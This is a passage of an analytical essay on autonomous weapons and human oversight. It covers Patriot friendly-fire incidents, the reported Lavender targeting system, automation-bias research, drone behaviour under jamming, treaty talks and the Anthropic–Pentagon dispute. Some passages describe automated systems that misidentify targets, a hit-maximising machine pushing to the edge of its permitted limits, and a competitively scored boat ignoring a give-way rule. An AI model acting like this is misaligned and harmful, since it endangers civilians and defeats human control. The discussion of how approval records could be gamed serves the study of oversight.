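After the Tornado shootdown, commanders wanted another check before any launch. According to Hawley, they left Patriot in automatic mode but put the launchers on standby, so that nothing could fire until someone made a launcher ready. On 2 April the system reported a nonexistent ballistic missile, an error Hawley attributes to radar interference. An officer at the battalion's command post gave the order "Bring your launchers to ready", intending only to prepare. But the batteries were still in automatic mode, and the first available launcher fired. The interceptor's seeker found a US Navy F/A-18 instead of a missile, and the interceptor hit the aircraft, killing its pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White.

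The official summary, as reported in the Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004), gives a different account. Two batteries and a command centre all mistook the aircraft for a missile, each unit's report made the others more confident, and the command centre ordered the launch of two missiles. The summary did not explain how the operators mistook an aircraft for a much faster missile. A spokeswoman said no disciplinary action was warranted, whereas Hawley says an Army board had recommended a reprimand for the officer. Superiors may have rejected that recommendation, but the two accounts of the launch are harder to reconcile. Hawley led the Army's later work on operators' vigilance and explains more about how the error happened, though he was writing 14 years afterwards. In both accounts, a person had to act before launch, and that safeguard failed.

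The summary also shows why agreement among several people may be a weak check. If three stations each mistake an aircraft for a missile one time in 100, and their errors are independent, all three will make the mistake together about one time in a million. If their errors come from the same software fault or interference, all three will make the mistake together about one time in 100.

### Nine missiles and 41,000 flights

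Patriot performed well against the weapons it was there to stop. The Defense Science Board (2005), a committee that advises the Pentagon, reports that the batteries engaged all nine ballistic missiles that threatened their assigned areas, with eight successes and one probable success. Coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties over the same 30 days, so the two mistaken shootings amount to roughly one for every 20,000 flights. By Hawley's count, they were also two of Patriot's 11 engagements. A small error rate per flight can account for a large share of the shots when nearly everything in the sky is friendly.

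The board judged that Patriot's largely automatic operation would suit a heavy missile attack but was poorly suited to the conditions in Iraq. It recommended more operator oversight and control, which would require changes to the software, displays and training. It also said the encrypted identification system had performed very poorly, as it had in many exercises.

Crews were not well prepared to provide that oversight. According to an Army briefing quoted in Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003), 12 years of training focused on ballistic missiles had let some of the skills needed to follow other air traffic "atrophy". Hawley adds that after the 1991 Gulf War, the Army staffed crews with less experienced people and trained them less because it had come to trust the automatic mode. In his view, an automated system with a poorly trained crew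 is in practice fully automated.

*Machine Failing* (2024) uses the Patriot shootings, among other cases, to argue that flaws in how armed forces buy and develop software contribute to accidents. The overly broad missile criteria fit that explanation well, because the crews could not have narrowed them by being more vigilant.

After the second shooting, the Air Force forbade Patriot crews to fire without its specific permission, even in self-defence. This protected friendly aircraft, but Hawley points out that ballistic missiles often arrive too fast for crews to get permission. Patriot did not fire again during the campaign, and no more enemy missiles came, so it never became clear how much the stricter rule weakened missile defence.

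The Army later taught crews to question the system's classifications and added checks to the launch process, but Hawley wrote in 2017 that similar errors still happened in tests when events departed from the script. Friendly fire is also still a danger at sea. Defense-Aerospace's *How USS Gettysburg Misidentified Friendly F/A-18 Super Hornets and Opened Fire* (2025) describes how a US warship destroyed one friendly jet and narrowly missed another in December 2024, though such a shooting does not by itself show that automation was at fault.

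### Lavender

The Patriot crews had about a minute because they believed a missile was coming at them. In the Gaza war that began in October 2023, Israeli officers reportedly made decisions in less time, though no incoming weapon forced them to hurry. *‘Lavender’* (Abraham, 2024) cites six Israeli intelligence officers who had used AI to generate targets in that war. They said a program called Lavender had marked as many as 37,000 Palestinians as suspected militants, whom the army could then bomb, often at home with their families. One officer reported spending about 20 seconds on each person, mainly to confirm that the target was male. The officers also said the army knew the system was wrong in about 10% of cases.

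If a tenth of those 37,000 people were wrongly marked, the list contained about 3,700 errors. Checking the target's sex would catch a woman listed by mistake but not a male ambulance driver. The 10% also excludes relatives and neighbours who died in strikes on correctly identified militants. A death toll cannot be calculated from these figures, because the 37,000 were people the system marked, not people the army killed.

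Human Rights Watch's *Questions and Answers* (2024) explains how such a system could work. The software finds patterns in data on people the military already suspects, then scores everyone else by how well they match. Officers choose the score above which a person can become a target, and a lower threshold produces more targets and probably more mistakes. A 2021 book by Yossi Sariel, then head of the Israeli signals intelligence unit, suggests warning signs such as belonging to a chat group with a suspect or repeatedly changing phones. But people who flee their homes in a war may change phones for innocent reasons. Fortune (2024) adds that the data reportedly included some civil defence workers.

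The IDF, Israel's military, denied this account in a reply to the Guardian. It said it does not use AI to identify terrorists or predict whether someone is one. It described the system as a database for cross-referencing intelligence, not a list of people it may attack, and said analysts must independently verify each target. It also denied any policy of killing tens of thousands of people in their homes.

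Part of this denial is hard to accept, because Human Rights Watch cites a February 2023 presentation in which an officer from the signals intelligence unit described machine learning "for finding new terrorists" and said the military had first used the tool in Gaza in 2021. Human Rights Watch believes the tool was either Lavender or something built on the same technology. The evidence for hasty reviews is weaker. The 20-second figure and the 10% error rate both come from anonymous officers, whose claims Fortune could not verify, although a rule that analysts must check each target does not show that they did. Human Rights Watch could not document when or where the military used these tools, or how much other intelligence it used with them. RUSI's *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza* finds that the evidence points to speed more than accuracy, but that nobody can fully test the claims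 without access to the systems.

Later reporting sometimes obscures this uncertainty. Gault (2026), in *AI Is Already 'Amplifying the Destruction' of War*, writes that the IDF told journalists it had not thoroughly vetted Lavender's lists. But that claim came from the anonymous officers, and the IDF said the opposite in its official reply.

If the officers are right, the army could have spent much longer checking each name. At 20 seconds each, one person could review 37,000 names in about 206 hours. At 20 minutes each, 50 people working eight hours a day would need about a month. The longer checks would have slowed the campaign and let some fighters escape, but a large army could have staffed them. Sariel's book had already called human approval part of a "bottleneck" in producing targets. An army that measures itself by the number of targets it produces will tend to see a careful reviewer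 as a bottleneck too.

### Do people defer to machines?

Automation bias is the tendency to rely too much on automated advice. The opposite tendency, algorithm aversion, leads people to reject automated advice that is better than their own judgement. Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, tested both with about 1,000 adults from each of nine countries, including the United States, China, Russia and Britain.

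Participants had to decide whether an aircraft belonged to their own country's military or an adversary's. They completed five practice rounds with feedback, then ten more in which they had seven or ten seconds to answer and part or all of the aircraft's features were hidden. In most rounds they then received a recommendation from an AI system or a human analyst and could change their answer. Some of the recommendations were wrong. The instructions described the adviser as either extensively tested or still in testing.

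Participants changed their answers 23% of the time overall. With an AI adviser, the estimated rate was 20% for people with the least experience, knowledge and familiarity with AI, 25% for those with a moderate amount, and 16% for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn interpret this as a sign that a little knowledge makes people overconfident in AI, while greater knowledge makes them more aware of its limits.

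People also changed their answers more often in the harder rounds, and less often if they had done well in practice. They followed a human adviser more readily than an AI when the adviser had been extensively tested, but preferred the AI when the adviser was still in testing.

The pattern is plausible, but these rates do not measure automation bias directly because they combine responses to good and bad advice, and changing a wrong answer after good advice is sensible. People with a strong background in AI may also have changed their answers less because they were right more often to begin with. The 16% figure is the least certain because it comes from a fitted curve at the top of the scale, where there were few participants. About three quarters of all participants scored below 0.32, and the highest score was 0.86.

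The participants were also members of the public with nothing at stake. Horowitz and Kahn argue that this matters little for a simple identification task, which junior personnel would normally do. But Laurent Gisel, a legal expert at the Red Cross, told Gault that people trust machines more when they are tired, stressed or in a hurry, which is "exactly the situation in which soldiers are". Patriot crews had years of experience with their system, but the Army had taught them to trust it. Experience probably helps only if it includes seeing the machine fail.

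Recent work on military decision support provides more information about the advice than about the people who receive it. Neither the 2026 study by Bagci and colleagues on air-mission planning nor the 2026 study by Solopova and colleagues on crisis simulations establishes how often an officer with a deadline would catch a bad recommendation.

An army could measure this by secretly adding known errors to the proposals its reviewers see in an exercise. If reviewers approved 45 of 50 such errors, their approval would provide little control, whatever the rules required. Hawley recommends related training, in which crews practise on "tough cases" and learn when to trust the system.

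### Hurried people or fixed limits?

If people review so badly under pressure, a machine with fixed limits might make fewer mistakes. Zampaglione and Castro note that fatigue, distress and mental overload slow drone crews down and cause errors, whereas software does not tire. A program applies the same limit to the hundredth target as to the first. Software may also be the only thing fast enough to respond to a large missile attack. If 20 missiles arrive within a minute, an operator has three seconds for each. Hawley criticizes Patriot but accepts that such attacks require a high level of automation, and he warns that operators who trust it too little could be overwhelmed.

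The Tornado case gives this argument only partial support. The software consistently applied the wrong criteria. Narrower criteria might have saved the aircraft without any human judgement, but a crew that waited or had better information about the airspace might also have saved it.

An army can also combine human review with a fixed rule, such as refusing any target near a known shelter. Suppose 100 of 1,000 proposed targets are wrong. Hurried reviewers catch 30 of the errors, leaving 70. The rule on its own would catch 50. If the reviewers and the rule miss different kinds of error, so that the rule catches half of the remaining 70, 35 are left. The rule will also block some lawful attacks.

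The more important objection is that comparing machines with hurried people assumes the people have to hurry. That assumption is usually fair in air defence, but an army working through a list of people or buildings can often slow down or assign more reviewers. In those cases, the machine should have to do better than a person with enough time. Some planned strikes are urgent, for instance when a commander appears somewhere briefly, but an army that treats every target on its list as urgent is hurrying by choice.

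### What remains once a drone is jammed

Once jamming cuts a drone's radio link, the operator controls it only through earlier decisions about the target, the area, the time limit and what the drone should do if the link fails.

That last decision involves a difficult trade-off. Suppose jamming cuts the link on 60 of 100 flights, and that on 5% of flights something happens afterwards that would lead a watching operator to call off the attack. If the drones carry on without a link, about three attacks go ahead that an operator would have stopped. If they all abandon the attack, this prevents those three but also 57 that the operator would have allowed, and the enemy learns that jamming is a reliable defence.

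A time limit on the operator's approval offers a compromise. A drone flying at 20 metres a second needs 100 seconds to cover the last two kilometres and 500 seconds to cover the last ten. If someone walks into the danger area once an hour on average, the chance of this happening before the drone arrives is about 3% for the shorter flight and 13% for the longer one. An approval that expires after two minutes would allow the shorter flight and stop the longer one. The limit would still work under jamming, which cannot interfere with the drone's internal clock.

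The approval also has to cover what the drone hits. If an operator selects one lorry and the drone loses sight of it behind a building, the software may lock on to a similar lorry on the other side, which the operator never approved. Engineers can make the drone abort the attack whenever it loses its original target, but then more attacks will fail against an enemy who knows how to hide. If they let it search for a replacement, as the drone in Zaporizhzhia reportedly searched for propane tanks, the operator controls only the kind of object it attacks and the area it searches.

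## What limits have governments and developers set?

Since 2021, the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) has called for a treaty that would set rules for every army to follow when deciding, before launch, what an autonomous weapon may attack, where and for how long.

### Two bans and a set of limits

The ICRC proposes banning autonomous weapons that target people and those whose effects their users cannot adequately predict, understand and explain. Armies could use other autonomous weapons only against objects that are military by nature, with limits on the duration, area and scale of attacks. A person would also have to be able to supervise the weapon and switch it off.

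The words "by nature" exclude many targets that the law of war allows. The law also lets a force attack an object because of its location, purpose or use, so a petrol station can become a lawful target if an army refuels there. Under the ICRC's rule, a person could still order that attack, but a machine could not select the station as a target. In August 2026, the ICRC asked government experts in Geneva to include this rule and the ban on targeting people in their draft text (ICRC, 2026).

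| Limit | Failure it addresses | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| No weapons with unpredictable effects | Tactics that appear late in training; blind spots like KataGo's | How predictable is predictable enough |
| No targeting of people | Attacks on soldiers who are wounded or surrendering | Vehicle crews and bystanders |
| Only objects that are military by nature | Target profiles that match civilian lorries or fuel tanks | Errors of recognition |
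| Place | Attacks where many civilians live | Civilians who enter the area; errors in the drone's position |
| Duration | Decisions that go out of date after launch | Changes within the permitted minutes |
| Scale | One error repeated across a fleet | The first few errors |

The ban on targeting people would remove the problem of false surrender for these weapons, because a machine that may attack only tanks and radars never has to estimate whether a soldier is surrendering. The ban would seriously disadvantage an army facing mostly infantry, because its self-guided drones could not search for soldiers when jamming cut off their pilots. Soldiers who climb out of a tank with their hands up would also still be in danger, because they would be standing next to a lawful target.

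The ban on unpredictable weapons is harder to apply. An army may know that its drone picks the wrong object once in 1,000 attacks on average, but not know which attack that will be. Requiring certainty about each attack would rule out almost every weapon that uses a learned image recogniser. But if the ban accepted a known average, it would allow weapons whose error rate holds only until the enemy changes its methods. A workable rule would probably have to require tests against people who are trying to deceive the weapon.

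These limits do not depend on what the machine maximises, which makes them easier to apply. Someone can tell that a drone has left its permitted area without understanding its reward function. But a machine that maximises hits will use the whole area and every permitted minute if that brings more hits, so the limits must be set where operating right up to them is still safe. They also do not cover software that only proposes targets, as Lavender reportedly did, because a person formally approves each attack.

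### What the Pentagon requires

The United States sets rules for autonomous weapons in Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, which the Pentagon issued in 2012 and revised in January 2023. The directive requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The appropriate level can vary from one weapon to another, and the directive does not require a person to approve each attack.

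Developers must show that a weapon works as expected in realistic conditions against "adaptive adversaries" who use countermeasures. The weapon must also complete its attacks within the time and area that its commander intended, or stop or request further instructions. Ukraine's test of guidance modules gave drones three tries to hit a moving vehicle. It would probably not meet the first requirement, because the announced test included no attempt to deceive the drones.

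Under a US Defense Department directive, senior officials must review most autonomous weapons before formal development and again before the armed forces field them. The main exemptions are for weapons that attack only targets an operator has selected, and for supervised systems that defend bases, ships or vehicles against incoming weapons. The deputy secretary of defense can waive the reviews when there is an urgent military need. The directive bans no category of weapon outright, so an autonomous weapon that targets people could pass the reviews.

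The directive is an internal order, so the defense secretary can rewrite it without a vote in Congress, although a 2023 law requires notifying Congress of changes. The Pentagon's January 2026 memo called for removing barriers to military AI, which suggests that a rewrite might loosen the directive's limits. Tan argued in July 2026 that the directive's definitions need an update but not an overhaul.

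Part of the difficulty is that the directive defines autonomous weapons by capability and semi-autonomous weapons by intended use. An autonomous weapon can select and attack targets without further human intervention. A semi-autonomous weapon is intended to attack only individual targets or "specific target groups" that an operator has selected. The label matters because semi-autonomous weapons are exempt from the senior reviews. If an operator tells a drone to attack any tank in a valley, a manufacturer could argue that the tanks are a group the operator selected. A critic could answer that the operator selected only a type of object and the drone will choose the target.

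### A definition in Geneva

Diplomats in Geneva have discussed limits on autonomous weapons under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty with 128 member states that restricts particular weapons through separate protocols. UN Secretary-General António Guterres wanted a binding agreement by the end of 2026, but the chair of the expert talks, Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, told reporters that the talks would miss that deadline, according to ThePrint.

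GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), a draft by the convention's expert group, described a lethal autonomous weapon system as a combination of weapons and technology that can identify, select and engage a target without intervention. According to an automatic United Nations transcript, In den Bosch said in September 2026 that the definition in the group's later version depends on what a system can do, not on its main function or the purpose of its design. On that reading, a Patriot battery set to wait for an operator's approval would seem to meet the definition, because it can also fire without approval.

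In den Bosch also explained that a "specific group of targets" means a group that the people planning the attack have themselves identified, such as a particular enemy formation. If people choose only a category and the system decides which objects within it to attack, the system falls under the definition. The definition would therefore cover the drone sent to attack any tank in a valley. It would also cover the Zaporizhzhia drone if, as investigators believe, its software chose among the propane tanks.

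The group adopted its report by consensus on 4 September, after 30 days of formal meetings over three years. In den Bosch presented it to member states the following week, according to the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties to the Convention*. The agreed text affirms that humanitarian law applies to these weapons and requires "control and human judgment" to comply with it. It also covers ways to reduce risk during a weapon's development and use, and responsibility for what the weapon does.

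The text is not binding, and several governments said it omitted important points. Austria complained that a few delegations had forced deletions at the last minute. France listed subjects that still needed work, including legal reviews of modified weapons, limits on a system's ability to change its own mission parameters, and standards for testing. These gaps matter most for weapons that learn or receive frequent updates, because the weapon in use may differ from the one lawyers and testers examined.

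Governments may interpret even the agreed wording differently. Türkiye joined the consensus on the understanding that "control and human judgment" sets no new legal standard and does not require constant, direct control of a weapon. The ICRC's proposal would go further by banning autonomous weapons from attacking certain targets, however their users exercise judgment.

### The November conference

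In their report, the experts left the next step to a review conference of all CCW members, held in Geneva from 16 to 21 November. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama wanted a binding protocol. *Cross-regional group of seven moves to launch AI weapons treaty talks* (Løvold, 2026) describes their plan for 25 days of negotiations and a draft protocol in 2027. Peru's ambassador, Elmer Schialer, who chaired the relevant committee, proposed 15 days of negotiations in each of the next two years and a draft by 2028.

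Russia told the September meeting that humanitarian law already applies fully to these weapons, that it saw no convincing case for new restrictions, and that each state should decide how to exercise human control. The United States praised the experts' text and asked for several more years of technical work, with voluntary exchanges about how states apply the law. JURIST reports that at the conference the United States favoured voluntary norms over immediate treaty prohibitions. Russia is right that existing law applies, but it does not specify how long a drone may search or how large an area it may cover. States that want a treaty argue that the laws of war were not written for automated decisions about targets.

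A clear majority of states supported negotiations, though its size depends on the question. *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons* gives Stop Killer Robots' count midway through the conference. JURIST describes the same 98 more cautiously, as states that support a binding text or are open to negotiating one. In a UN General Assembly committee on 29 October, 163 countries voted for the CCW to move to negotiations and nine abstained. The United States, Russia, Belarus, North Korea and Israel voted against, according to Løvold (2026), in *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes*. The resolution asked for "an instrument", which a government could support without wanting a binding treaty.

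The CCW decides by consensus, so one state can block the rest. Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, describes how the wording changed on the last night of the meeting. At about two in the morning, the draft proposed to "negotiate" an instrument that included prohibitions and restrictions. Russia reportedly objected to both the word "negotiate" and the mention of prohibitions and restrictions. By half past three, "negotiate" had become "elaborate" and that mention was gone. Løvold favours a treaty, and the meeting was closed, but the final wording is consistent with this account.

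The final document gives the experts two years, 2027 and 2028, to draft an instrument, and postpones deciding whether the instrument will be binding. It does not authorise treaty negotiations. *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus* (Ziegler, 2026) reproduces a statement in which the Swiss foreign ministry called the outcome "a significant step forward". The ICRC regretted the lack of a clear mandate to negotiate a treaty.

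The new mandate goes slightly further than the old one, which was to formulate "a set of elements of an instrument" (quoted in United Nations, 2025), because it calls for writing the instrument itself. Once a draft is complete, governments would have to object to particular rules instead of to the idea of having any. The United States and Russia can still prevent the draft from becoming binding, and they have just shown they are willing to resist.

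Supporters of an autonomous weapons treaty could negotiate it elsewhere, as states did for the treaties banning anti-personnel landmines in 1997 and cluster munitions in 2008. Russia, China and the United States joined neither. In 2025 Estonia, Finland, Latvia, Lithuania and Poland decided to leave the landmine treaty, citing the danger from Russia. If the major military powers stayed out of a treaty on autonomous weapons, its members would probably face similar pressure to leave.

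### Agreements between rivals

Rivals can reduce some dangers without banning any weapon. *AI and International Stability* (2021), from the Washington think tank CNAS, recommends confidence-building measures, which typically use transparency, notification and monitoring to prevent unintended conflict. These measures depend on an interest both sides share, and a purely competitive objective would give that interest no weight.

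One model is the Incidents at Sea agreement that the United States and the Soviet Union signed in 1972, after years of dangerous encounters between their navies. It required ships to avoid collisions and banned simulated attacks on the other side's vessels. The two navies agreed on signals and met every year to discuss incidents. The agreement did not limit the number of ships on either side or the weapons they carried.

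A similar agreement for uncrewed craft could set rules for when each machine gives way. Without such a rule, in game theory's symmetrical solution, the two patrol boats in the earlier example each hold course 10% of the time, so they collide in one encounter out of 100 and each averages −0.1. If the boats' positions determine which one turns, and each is equally likely to have to turn, they never collide and each averages zero.

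A boat that counts only its own losses gains nothing by breaking this rule, because it does best to turn when its opponent will hold course and to hold course when its opponent will turn. But a boat with the competitive score does better by holding course whatever its opponent does, so it would ignore an instruction to turn. Engineers would have to change the score or make the rule a limit that the machine cannot override.

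CNAS points out that human crews can follow an order such as "defend our territorial claims, but don't start a war", whereas an autonomous system follows its programming. Rules for encounters would therefore have to be more exact for machines than they were for ships' captains. They would need to cover distances, signals and what a machine does when it gets no reply.

Notification can make a sudden change look less threatening. In the hold-or-strike example, a side that counts only its own losses should strike first if it thinks the chance of an enemy attack is above one third. If a rival switches its border defences to automatic without explanation, that side's estimate might jump to 40%. Notice of a scheduled test might reduce it to 10% and make waiting the better choice. However, an attacker can also announce an exercise as cover.

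Hotlines let leaders stop an accidental exchange of fire, but only if it lasts long enough for someone to call. In the earlier example of two automated border forces, the firing grew about 23-fold in six minutes. If both sides had agreed that their systems would stop after three responses until a person restarted them, the last response would have been only about 2.2 times as large as the first shot, and the leaders would have had time to talk. Each side would still have to accept the risk that the other would use the pause to attack.

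Rival governments have found it easiest to agree on keeping people in nuclear decisions. In November 2024 Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed that humans should maintain control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Neither country can inspect the other's command system, but each has its own reasons not to let a machine start a nuclear war. The statement allows software that detects attacks or ranks options, so a leader could still make the final decision based on a false alarm like the one Petrov faced.

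### Anthropic and the Pentagon

Developers can also set limits through their terms of sale. Anthropic, which makes the Claude language models, sought assurances that the Pentagon would not use Claude for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. The government refused to accept any restrictions, and the Pentagon designated the company a supply-chain risk, a label normally associated with suppliers that an enemy might use for sabotage.

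Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued in February 2026 that current models were not reliable enough to run fully autonomous weapons. The company also argued that the government was punishing it for its views. The Pentagon held that it should be free to use the technology for any lawful purpose, and that a private supplier should not decide which military operations go ahead. It also told the courts that Anthropic's ability to influence its own models was a security risk.

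The courts have disagreed. In August 2026 a federal court in California found that a parallel designation under a different law was unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's speech. On 25 September a federal appeals court upheld the Pentagon's designation by two votes to one, accepting the security argument. On 13 October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case* (2026). The law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer reported in *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) that the appeals court's ruling still stood in mid-November.

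The security argument has some force, because an army needs to know that its software will not change or stop working during an operation. But it could apply to any supplier that updates its products, including those that accept all the Pentagon's terms. It also gives an army more reason to see a developer as a risk if the developer can enforce its limits effectively. The developer needs access to usage records to check how a customer uses a model, and some control over the model to stop a forbidden use.

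If the developer has no such access, it has to rely on the customer's promise to follow its limit. A refusal can still matter if no other supplier has an equally good model, because replacing the model takes time. It matters much less when competitors will accept the contract, and it has no effect on weapons that run on freely available image-recognition software.

### What could an inspector check?

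Inspectors cannot easily check software, so the easiest limits to verify are those on behaviour that the other side can observe. A navy can track a rival's uncrewed boat by radar and see whether it kept its distance. Wreckage can also provide evidence. In Zaporizhzhia, the lack of an antenna in the wreckage suggested that nobody could have called off the attack, but the wreckage could not show how specifically the operator had chosen the target.

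Human approval leaves less visible evidence. In *Compliance Measures for an Autonomous Weapons Convention* (2013), Mark Gubrud and Jürgen Altmann propose that armies keep secure records of each attack and the person responsible for it. A cryptographic fingerprint, a short code computed from the record, would reveal any later change without disclosing the record's contents. After a suspicious attack, inspectors could ask to see particular records.

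Such records would work best if inspectors could choose them at random. If 5% of attacks had no human approval, a random sample of 59 records would include at least one of them about 95% of the time. But an army at war would be reluctant to open its records to inspectors, and it could leave some attacks out. A record of approval also shows only that someone pressed a button. The time spent on each decision would be more informative, since a long series of 20-second approvals would be hard to explain. However, reviewers could learn to leave the file open longer.

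How quickly inspectors must detect cheating depends on how much a government cares about the future. In the earlier prisoner's dilemma over autonomy, a state gains 1 by automating alone, and each side loses 2 if both automate. Suppose the states face this choice every month, and the other state automates permanently once it discovers the cheating. If a government values each month 10% less than the one before, it benefits from cheating only if the cheating stays secret for at least 11 months. If it values each month half as much as the one before, perhaps because it fears it will soon lose a war, two months of secrecy are enough. If the cheating can never be detected, the government always gains from it.

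States can still keep a limit that no one can verify if they would gain little by breaking it. The CCW's 1995 protocol on blinding lasers doesn't provide for inspections, yet armies have not made such lasers a regular weapon, perhaps because they have other effective ways to disable an enemy. A ban on weapons that behave unpredictably might hold for a similar reason, at least when those weapons would endanger an army's own troops. States would gain more by breaking a limit on self-guided drones, which offer a large advantage when communications are jammed.

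Countries may break an agreed limit even when violations are easy to detect. CNAS warns that restraint has often collapsed under the pressures of war, even when both sides wanted it. In 1936, major naval powers agreed that submarines must not sink merchant ships without first bringing the people on board to safety. Violations were easy to see, but a submarine that surfaced to give a warning risked being attacked. The United States ordered unrestricted submarine warfare against Japan within hours of the attack on Pearl Harbor in 1941.

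Militaries would face similar pressure to break the ban on targeting people on a front line full of infantry where signals are jammed. Limits on hardware could make compliance easier to check. A missile whose only sensor homes in on radar signals cannot search for a person, and experts can confirm this by examining a captured missile. A drone with a camera can search for either tanks or soldiers, and a software update can switch it from one to the other.
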